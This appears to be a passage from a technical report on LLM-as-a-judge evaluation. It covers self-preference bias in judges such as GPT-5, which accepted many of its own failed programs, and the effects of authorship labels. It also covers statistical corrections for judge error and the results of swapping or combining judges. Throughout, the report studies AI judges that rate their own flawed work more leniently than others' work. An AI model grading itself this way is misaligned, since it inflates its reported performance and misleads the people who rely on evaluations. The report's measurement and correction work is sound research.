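| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
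| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 79% | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
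| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code but had by far the highest ratio. Its own code failed 337 tests, and it wrongly accepted the code on 128 of them (38%). Those 337 cases barely affect its accuracy because they make up only about 0.5% of its verdicts on all 12 models. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 wrongly accepted only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. If it had accepted 5%, the ratio would have been 7.6 instead of about 20.

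A high ratio can produce a small error in the score, because the error also depends on how often the code fails. GPT-5's code failed only about 6% of the tests, so accepting 38% of those failures instead of 1.9% adds about 2 percentage points to its self-graded score. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of only 1.34, but its code failed 37% of the tests, so accepting 77.8% of those failures instead of 57.9% adds about 7 points. These estimates leave out false alarms.

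The IFEval ratios are much closer to 1. Eleven of the 12 are above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found the difference statistically significant for only two judges. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on just 32 failures, of which it accepted 7.

### When the criteria are subjective

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubrics, which cover accuracy and also qualities such as tone. No program can check them, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five LLMs as the reference. Six of the 12 judges had a ratio of 1 or less, and GPT-5 again had the highest ratio.

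The researchers also compared each judge's overall scores with the panel's, after subtracting the judge's average difference from the panel across all 12 models. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale and GPT-5 by 4.6. Five judges underrated themselves.

Some of Gemma's 10.9 points may come from poor judging, which tends to raise weak models' scores and lower strong ones'. Gemma underrated GPT-5, the strongest model, by 12.5 points. But it raised the scores of the two Llama models, which were weaker than Gemma, by only 0.5 and 1.6 points, while it raised those of the two larger models in its own family by 5.8 and 8.5. That pattern looks more like a preference for its own family. Poor judging also can't explain GPT-5's bonus to itself.

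The panel may hide some self-preference because it includes a model from each judge's family. When Pombal and colleagues rebuilt the panel without models from the judge's family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The other ten ratios changed by 0.02 or less.

Leaving out a family doesn't remove mistakes that all the families make. On IFEval and LiveCodeBench rubrics that every responder had failed, the largest judges from the five families agreed more than they would by chance, so they tended to accept the same failures. A HealthBench panel with the same tendency would record these shared errors as correct verdicts.

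### How much is ordinary judging error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (ICML 2026) that most reported self-preference is an artefact of weak judging. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. It will then pick its own wrong answer fairly often by guessing, and earlier studies counted those picks as bias.

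Their control keeps the question and the better response the same, but replaces the judge's inferior response with an inferior response from another model:

excess = P(judge picks its own inferior response) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior response)

If the judge is only guessing, the two probabilities are equal and the excess is zero. Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to 37,448 comparisons, reproducing the methods of four earlier studies. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one.

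The control also changes the apparent effect of model size. Using the responses that Chen and colleagues had released for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Roytburg and colleagues obtained these figures for the Qwen2.5 models:

| Judge size (parameters) | Picks its own inferior response | Excess over another model's inferior response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
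| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, which supports the suspicion that its DBG score of 41.7 points came from poor judging. Larger judges picked their own inferior responses less often, but a larger share of those picks depended on who had written the response.

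The 10.4% average understates the problem for some large judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points above the control. Qwen2.5-72B did so 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points above the control. But on one set of news articles, GPT-4 was 22.8 points less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest gave few wrong answers to test; Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave only 50 on MMLU.

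*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that stronger models were often no less biased. The researchers tested 20 models on pairs of responses of nearly equal quality and compared how often each judge picked its own response with a baseline that excluded its responses. A pair counted as equal if the average scores from two other LLMs were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Those two LLMs differed by more than 0.25 points on about half of the responses they both scored, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal.

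Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict doesn't reliably help. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, and the Qwen models seemed to become more biased. When Pombal and colleagues explicitly set Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

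Even if the excess is zero, a self-graded score can be far too high, because the judge may be just as lenient with everyone else. The control can also subtract errors caused by the judge's own beliefs, since it may accept those errors from any model. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Their objection to blaming the judge's errors on authorship gives no reason to trust a self-graded score.

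### Does the objection apply to GPT-5's ratio?

The ratio already includes part of this control, since it compares a judge's errors on its own failures with its errors on other models' failures. But these failures are on different tests, so GPT-5's ratio could be high because its few mistakes are on hard tests and are hard to spot.

Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping the generated programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. Of the four main groups, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest to grade and 7.4 in the next. It was zero in the easiest, where GPT-5 accepted none of its own failed programs. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was only 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, so grading difficulty could account for much of its overall ratio of 5.97.

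A stricter check uses only tests that GPT-5 and one other strong model both failed, which is close to Roytburg and colleagues' control.

| Other model | Tests both models failed | GPT-5's ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 209 | 5.5 | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 221 | 7.1 | 3.9 to 23.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 247 | 12.3 | 6.5 to 39.0 |

The objection explains only part of the 20.15. On HealthBench, the same check left GPT-5 with ratios of 1.30 to 1.46, based on more than 7,000 shared failures for each pair.

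Two programs can still fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5's bugs may be subtler, or they may come from beliefs the model holds. The ratio can't separate either explanation from GPT-5 preferring its own work.

### Wording, recognition and labels

A judge could also accept its own flawed steps for reasons unrelated to their content. It may favour familiar wording, recognise its own text, or respond to a label that names it as the author.

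Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. If familiarity explained all self-preference, the ratio should return to 1 when a judge's own outputs are compared with equally predictable outputs from other models. Pombal and colleagues got ratios of 0.94 on IFEval, 1.03 on HealthBench and 1.48 on LiveCodeBench for the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to nine open models. Only the LiveCodeBench result clearly counts against the explanation, and its confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.61. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

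Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style, which cut the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7% to 7.2%. Wording evidently affects the score, but this result doesn't show why, since rewriting makes a response both less familiar to the judge and harder to recognise as its own.

To test recognition, Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when judges correctly identified their own code and 0.72 when they attributed it to another model. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78), and on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09) it could be due to chance. Causation could also run the other way, because a judge may be more likely to claim code that looks correct to it.

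In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' own wording by having ten LLMs each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including coherence. Coherence here means that the elements fit into one story without contradictions, so the score doesn't measure whether reasoning steps follow from one another.

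Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but this was mostly because some models made better selections. The average bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points after controlling for selection quality and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same marks.

The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised the average score by 0.43 points and the coherence score by 0.29 compared with the other label, regardless of which model had made the selection. Most judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's.

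When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, a self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. They didn't test reasoning with a known error, so the study provides no false-positive rate.

Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity isn't a major cause of self-preference, since each model had a distinctive pattern of choices but didn't favour its own selections in the blind test. That is weak evidence about familiar *wording*, because every model chose from the same sentences. Judges could still normally favour their own phrasing, which this experiment removed. But familiarity can't explain the effect of false labels, so labels must have an effect of their own.

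Authorship labels, familiar wording and self-recognition could all inflate a coherence score even if the judge shares none of the responder's mistaken beliefs, because they depend on how a step is worded or who supposedly wrote it. The evidence is strongest for labels, but a label matters only if the judge learns who wrote the trace, for example when a model grades its answer in the same conversation. Familiar wording and self-recognition could still affect a blind evaluation, since the model writes its reasoning trace in its own words. Familiar wording could also raise the scores of related models that write similarly.

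## Estimating the judge's error rates and correcting the score

Researchers can correct a coherence score if they know how often the judge accepts flawed steps in a given responder's work and how often it rejects sound ones. They don't need to know why it accepts flawed steps. Simple algebra then turns the judge's score into an estimate of the true one. Getting the rates is harder because they can differ between responders, so rates measured on one model's reasoning can produce a precise-looking but badly wrong correction for another's.

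### Building a calibration set

The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of steps or traces that have both a trusted label and the judge's verdict. The label and the verdict must be based on the same criterion and cover the same step or whole trace. The judge should grade the calibration set with the same prompt it uses for the test, because a different prompt can change both rates.

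People usually supply the labels, and the correction treats those labels as true. Suppose 100 steps are flawed and the judge accepts 30 of them. If the labellers miss 20 of those 30, the calibration set will contain only 80 labelled flaws, of which the judge accepted 10. Its false-positive rate will look like 12.5% instead of 30%. Park and colleagues found that people often overlook missing steps, so this is a real risk for that kind of flaw. Labellers who can see the judge's verdict may also defer to it, which would lower the measured rate in the same way, so they should label the steps without seeing it.

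The estimate of specificity depends only on the flawed items. If the judge accepts 3 of 10 flawed items, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 11% to 60%. If it accepts 30 of 100, the interval runs from 22% to 40%. When 90% of a responder's steps are sound, a random sample needs about 1,000 labeled steps to include 100 flawed ones. Searching for flaws only among the steps the judge rejected would be quicker, but it would miss the flaws the judge accepted and make specificity look too high. Planting errors is another shortcut, but a judge may catch them more or less often than the responder's natural mistakes.

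The calibration items should also come from the responder under test. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was lenient towards its own code, and a calibration set made from other models' code would have missed almost all of that leniency.

### Why agreement and kappa are not enough

Researchers often validate a judge with a single figure, such as its agreement with human labels or Cohen's kappa, which adjusts that agreement for chance. Neither figure shows whether the judge's errors raise or lower the score. The two invented judges below grade the same set of steps, half of which are sound.

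| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Specificity | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Agreement with labels | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reported score (true score 0.50) | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If only a tenth of the steps were sound, judge X's kappa would fall to 0.25, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines how judge errors affect rankings. A judge with 91% agreement can misstate a score by up to 9 points, and it may overrate one model while underrating another. If agreement is all we know about the judge, we can trust its ranking of two models only when their true scores differ by more than 18 points.

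### The Rogan-Gladen correction

On average, the judge's score equals its false-positive rate plus (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times the true score. Solving for the true score gives:

corrected score = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. The denominator, which is also the slope of the straight-line formula, is called Youden's J. The correction is impossible when J is zero, and dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the score or the two rates.

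In the invented self-grading example, model A gives its own reasoning a score of 0.80 and accepts 95% of sound steps. Suppose its specificity is 0.665 on other models' outputs but only 0.35 on its own, because it agrees with all of its own beliefs.

| Where researchers measured specificity | Specificity | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' outputs | 0.665 | 0.465 / 0.615 | 0.76 |
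| Model A's own outputs | 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.50 |

The second result is right, since half of model A's steps are sound. The first removes only 4 of the 30 points of inflation.

Three estimates go into the correction, and each has its own sampling error. A small error in the score changes the result by 1/J times as much. For specificity the multiplier is (1 − θ)/J, and for sensitivity it is −θ/J, where θ is the true score. Squaring the multipliers and adding up the three variances gives:

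variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judge's score on n test items, q₀ is its specificity estimated on m₀ flawed calibration items, and q₁ is its sensitivity estimated on m₁ sound ones. In practice, researchers use the corrected score in place of θ.

With 1,000 test items and 100 calibration items of each kind, the three terms for model A's own outputs are 0.00016, 0.00057 and 0.00012. Their sum divided by 0.30² is about 0.0094. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.097, so the corrected score is 0.50 ± 0.19 at 95% confidence. Even an unlimited number of test items would only reduce the margin to ±0.17, because two thirds of the variance comes from the specificity estimate.

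The wrong calibration gives a narrower interval, 0.76 ± 0.08, which excludes the true score. The formula accounts for random sampling variation but not for the bias from using error rates measured on a different responder. It also treats the items as independent, which steps from the same trace usually aren't. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) instead uses the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, and resamples in units that match the evaluation's design. For step verdicts, that would mean resampling whole traces.

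The published method adjusts the interval slightly for small samples, for example by adding one success and one failure to each calibration count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tests this method in simulations with 1,000 test items, 200 calibration items, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The adjusted intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, whatever that score was. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true scores.

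The researchers also estimated win rates for the six Chatbot Arena models they had ranked. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the labelled comparisons used for calibration, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide on average, which is too wide to distinguish models whose win rates differ by only a few percentage points.

Correcting coherence scores on a scale from 1 to 5 requires more than two error rates. Researchers estimate how often the judge gives each mark to items that deserve each mark, then invert that table. In the paper's simulation of 1,000 items in six categories, with 200 calibration items, the judge put about 312 items in one of the middle categories when 250 belonged there. The correction lowered this to about 265, but the standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8 items because 200 labels had to cover many more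 error rates. Researchers may need to merge rare categories before applying the correction.

### How many labels, and of which kind

In the paper's example, about 200 calibration labels, half for each kind of item, are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1. The example assumes unlimited test items, a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70 and a judge's score of 0.30. This case is unusually easy because a judge with those rates gives a score of 0.30 when nothing is sound. The corrected score is therefore 0, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. If the judge's score is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.33, and the variance formula gives about 880 labels for the same interval length.

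An unequal split can lower that number. The paper's adaptive strategy starts with a pilot of 10 flawed and 10 sound items, which gives rough error rates. It then divides the rest of the budget according to this rule:

flawed items / sound items = (1/score − 1) × √(false-positive rate / false-alarm rate)

The rule assigns more labels to flawed items when the judge's score is low or when false positives are common compared with false alarms. In the case with a score of 0.50, it assigns 1.7 labels to flawed items for each label assigned to a sound item, and reduces the total number of labels from about 880 to about 750.

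The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, which is far from true when model A grades itself. For a budget of 200, it gives 95 flawed items and 105 sound ones. The variance formula gives roughly 137 and 63, although this only reduces the margin from 0.19 to 0.18. Nobody knows which steps are flawed until someone has labelled them, so a team without an existing labelled pool may have to label many sound steps it doesn't need.

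Researchers could also ignore the judge and average the human labels. If 100 of 200 randomly chosen steps from model A are labeled sound, the average is 0.50 ± 0.07. Using the same 200 labels to calibrate the correction gave a margin of error of ± 0.19, even with 1,000 extra verdicts from the judge.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the correction does better. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and test items are unlimited, both must be above about 0.85. When both are 0.90, the correction has the lower variance for true scores between about 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges the researchers tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction does better depends on the task as well as the judge.

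### Prediction-powered inference and efficient estimators

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of a random sample of labels. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled items and subtracts it from the judge's score on the rest:

PPI estimate = judge's score on the test items + average of (label − verdict) on the calibration items

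For model A, the judge's score is 0.80 and the average of label minus verdict is 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30. Adding them again gives 0.50. PPI has no small denominator to magnify errors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI always has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Plain PPI can still do worse than the labels alone, because it gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

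PPI++ estimate = average label + λ × (judge's score on test items − judge's score on calibration items)

The estimate is the average of the human labels when λ = 0 and plain PPI when λ = 1. Researchers choose the λ that minimises the variance, so a judge whose verdicts barely predict the human labels gets a weight near zero.

The 2026 paper also derives an efficient estimator, which has the lowest possible large-sample variance under its assumptions. It uses the calibration set to estimate how often a step is sound after each verdict. When model A accepts one of its own steps, the step is sound 59.4% of the time, and when it rejects one, the step is sound 12.5% of the time. Since it accepts 80% of steps, the estimate is 0.80 × 0.594 + 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.50. For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is equivalent to PPI++ with the best λ. Their variance formulas imply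 the same for maximum likelihood, which finds the true score and error rates that best fit all the data. The efficient estimator can do better than PPI++ on a scale from 1 to 5, where true quality may not rise by equal amounts from one mark to the next.

The table shows the results of the variance formulas for 200 randomly chosen labelled steps and 1,000 other steps that have only the judge's verdict. The true score is 0.50 and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95.

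| Method | 95% margin if specificity is 0.35 | 95% margin if specificity is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 0.19 | ± 0.06 |
| Human labels alone | ± 0.07 | ± 0.07 |
| PPI | ± 0.07 | ± 0.05 |
| PPI++ or the efficient estimator | ± 0.07 | ± 0.04 |

With the weak judge, PPI++ does barely better than the labels alone (0.065 against 0.069), and plain PPI does slightly worse (0.075). With the strong judge, all three corrections do better than the labels alone.

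PPI and the efficient estimators gain this precision from a stricter assumption, that the labelled items are a random sample of the items under evaluation. A calibration set that oversamples flawed steps would suit Rogan-Gladen but would bias the other estimators unless researchers reweighted it.

### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

Sometimes researchers know only a range for the judge's error rates. If model A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity between 0.30 and 0.41, a judge's score of 0.80 implies a true score between 0.40 and 0.58. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds in maximum likelihood estimation. The method finds the combination of true score, sensitivity and specificity within the bounds that makes the observed labels and verdicts most probable. The paper estimates a failure rate, so its "positive"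 is a flawed response and its "true positive rate" is what this report calls specificity.

Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the labelled items, so no outside knowledge is needed. They use the range that contains the error rate with 75% probability. If model A rejected 35 of 100 flawed steps, the range for its specificity would be about 0.30 to 0.41. The bounds become narrower as more items are labelled.

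Narrow bounds reduce the variance, but they bias the estimate if the true rate lies outside them. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for a smaller total error. Their method had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than other methods that treated all the items as one group. A version with separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative. These reductions make the typical error up to about 5% and 16% smaller, respectively. The gains were largest with few labels.

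Setting the bounds from other models' outputs would be risky when a model grades itself. For example, bounds of 0.60 to 0.73 on model A's specificity would exclude the true value of 0.35 and keep the estimate near the wrong value of 0.76.

### When the share of flawed items changes

PPI's variance advantage holds only while the calibration items represent the test items, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that they often don't. Teams may collect labels once and reuse them for months while the test questions or the responder changes. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and 75% of the calibration items are sound but only 50% of the test items are. The judge's false positives and false negatives cancel on the calibration set, so PPI subtracts nothing and reports the raw score of 0.60 for the test items. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.60 +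 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50, which is correct.

Rogan-Gladen works here because it uses the judge's separate error rates for sound and flawed items, and those rates don't depend on how many items of each kind there are. In the paper's simulations, it stayed unbiased when the calibration and test sets had different shares of sound items, while PPI and the other calibrated methods became biased.

That result assumes that the judge's rates of accepting flawed items and sound items have not changed. The paper justifies this by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both sets, but acknowledges that length, style or the type of prompt could change the rates. It suggests estimating separate rates for, say, short and long responses as one remedy. A change of responder is a difficult case, and so are harder questions, which may produce more flawed steps and also flaws that are harder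 to catch.

### Sharing one calibration across models

Fiedler tested how much damage a change of responder can do. If researchers measure the error rates on model B and use them to correct model A's score, the bias in a large sample is:

bias = [θ × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − θ) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)] / J on B

Here θ is model A's true score. In the self-grading example, the formula gives (0.50 × 0.315)/0.615 = 0.26, which is the difference between 0.50 and 0.76.

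Shared calibration is even less useful for comparing two models. Both corrections use the same specificity and the same J, so the gap between the corrected scores is the raw gap divided by J. As long as J is positive, the correction can't change which model ranks higher. If the raw scores rank the models wrongly, the correction makes the false gap larger.

Fiedler found this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A third of the questions served for calibration. On biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge most methods missed this:

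| Method | Calibration labels | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | none | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | Qwen 2.5 only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | both models, twice as many | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate | both models, same total as shared | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval did not indicate the error. PPI++ used the same number of labels and got the direction right, but it overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions, so the overstatement probably reflects which questions happened to be in the calibration set.

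Most of the mismatch came from false alarms. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It accepted similar shares of their incorrect responses, 60.5% and 65.2%. Some of the false alarms may not be the judge's mistakes, because the trusted label recorded whether the final answer was right, while the judge assessed the reasoning. If the judge correctly rejected incomplete reasoning that led to a right answer, that would still count as a false alarm. This makes the study weak evidence about how well these judges assess reasoning, but it doesn't affect the warning about sharing error rates between models.

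Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to share calibration between the models, and on biology the interval excluded zero for both judges. But an interval that includes zero doesn't make sharing safe, because J depends on the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a higher sensitivity can offset a lower specificity.

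On the engineering questions, for example, Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen (0.64 against 0.80), while its sensitivity was slightly higher (0.71 against 0.65). The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction estimated a 20.8-point lead for Gemma 3 when the true lead was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem.

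Either check requires labels from both models, so shared calibration no longer saves much labeling. Once a team has a random sample of labels for each model, PPI++ is usually the better choice. Rogan-Gladen remains useful when the calibration set has a different share of flawed items than the set being scored, if there is evidence that the judge's error rates carry over. A team without that evidence could at least report the corrected score under several plausible specificities. For model A, specificities from 0.35 to 0.665 would give corrected scores from 0.50 to 0.76.

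### How many labels a judge can save

Even the best correction needs human labels, and Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many of them a judge can replace. They consider unbiased methods that combine a random sample of labels with any number of judge's verdicts. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the yes-or-no labels and verdicts:

maximum saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 100 labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 200 labels alone. In terms of the judge's error rates, ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)], where p is the judge's average score.

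Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it grades. If the judge's agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the saving factor can't exceed 2. For coherence, the theorem would apply if 92.5% of a responder's steps were sound and the judge agreed with the labels on 90.7% of all its steps. If that judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, as in an earlier example, the actual factor is only about 1.06, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts would be as useful as about 106 labels alone.

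The limit is stricter for Rogan-Gladen. With a random calibration set and unlimited test items, the variance formula gives a saving factor of ρ²/(1 − ρ²), which exceeds 1 only if ρ² is above 0.5. So whenever the theorem applies, averaging the human labels is at least as precise as using them to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Rogan-Gladen can still save work if suitable labels already exist from an earlier evaluation.

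Model A's self-grading doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because its verdicts agree with the labels on 65% of steps and its true score is only 50%. The saving is still small, a factor of at most 1.16, because a judge that accepts most of its own flawed steps adds little information.

In tests on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found factors above 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor stayed below 2 for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for models of similar or greater ability.

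The theorem allows larger savings when judging is much easier than answering, or when researchers have enough data to train a specialised judge. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the responder, the upper limit for PPI++ rises from 2 to 8.

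## Replacing the judge and combining several judges

Researchers who lack the human labels needed to correct a judge's scores often have a second judge grade the same outputs, or combine the verdicts of several judges. Comparing two judges' scores shows how much a score depends on the choice of judge, but not which judge is right. A majority vote among several judges can remove mistakes that only a few of them make, but mistakes that most of them share will remain.

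### Grading the same outputs twice

In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) generated test conversations for AI agents that use software tools such as Slack and Git. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the conversations, and a Gemini judge scored their coherence as an average of five qualities, including logical flow, completeness and relevance. The researchers then had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B grade the same conversations with the same instructions.

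| Tool set | Coherence, Gemini judge | Coherence, Qwen judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 0.938 | 0.707 | −0.231 |
| Redis | 0.902 | 0.766 | −0.136 |
| Elasticsearch | 0.902 | 0.744 | −0.158 |
| Illustrator | 0.855 | 0.604 | −0.251 |
| Selenium | 0.850 | 0.655 | −0.195 |
| Filesystem | 0.825 | 0.701 | −0.124 |
| Git | 0.757 | 0.647 | −0.110 |

Coherence scores were lower on all seven tool sets, by 0.16 on average, and the ranking changed. Slack fell from first to third, and Illustrator replaced Git in last place. The paper gives a rank correlation of 0.46 between the two orders, although the averages in the table imply about 0.6. The same judges also scored whether the conversations used the tools correctly, but that average barely changed, so the Qwen judge was stricter about coherence in particular. The two judges' scores for individual conversations correlated at 0.79 for tool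 use but only 0.42 for coherence.

Self-preference could explain part of the gap, because a Gemini judge graded a Gemini model's text. The paper's main text names Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but an appendix names Flash Lite, the model that wrote the conversations. Because the judge graded only one model's output, the experiment can't distinguish self-preference from leniency towards all models.

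*VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used three responders, which makes that separation easier. It tested ways to make small models follow organisational values, such as integrity and confidentiality, in 800 workplace scenarios. A judge checked each response against every value relevant to its scenario, and the scenario counted only if the response complied with all of them. This score measures compliance rather than coherence, but many coherence scores use the same all-or-nothing rule. The table gives the results for the unmodified models.

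| Responder | Judge from the same family | Passed, Qwen2.5-32B judge | Passed, Mistral-Small-24B judge | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen judge | 60.8% | 44.8% | 16.0 points |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral judge | 63.9% | 46.6% | 17.3 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | neither | 61.6% | 44.4% | 17.2 points |

If each judge favoured its own model family, replacing the Qwen judge with the Mistral judge should lower the Qwen responder's score the most and the Mistral responder's the least. The differences are small and in the opposite direction. The Qwen judge is evidently more lenient than the Mistral judge towards all three responders.

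The two judges agreed on 87.6% of individual verdicts, pooled over several experiments, but their scores differ by 16 to 17 points. Scenarios involve 4.3 values on average, so under the all-or-nothing rule a modest difference in strictness on individual verdicts produces a larger difference in scores.

The more lenient judge, Qwen, may have been the more accurate one. Two annotators labelled 248 of the verdicts, and their labels agreed better with Qwen's (kappa of 0.40 and 0.43) than with Mistral's (0.27 and 0.30). Where Qwen differed from the annotators, it was usually stricter, so even its higher scores may have been too low. This evidence is weak, though, because the two annotators agreed little with each other (kappa of 0.25).

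Changing the judge affected the scores more than the comparisons between methods. Mittal and colleagues checked nine differences between their method and its alternatives, and all nine kept their direction under the Mistral judge. For Mistral-7B, the gain over the unmodified model was 11.4 points with one judge and 11.1 with the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain shrank from 8.9 to 6.2 points. In a further check with different settings, one small difference changed direction but was not statistically significant under either judge.

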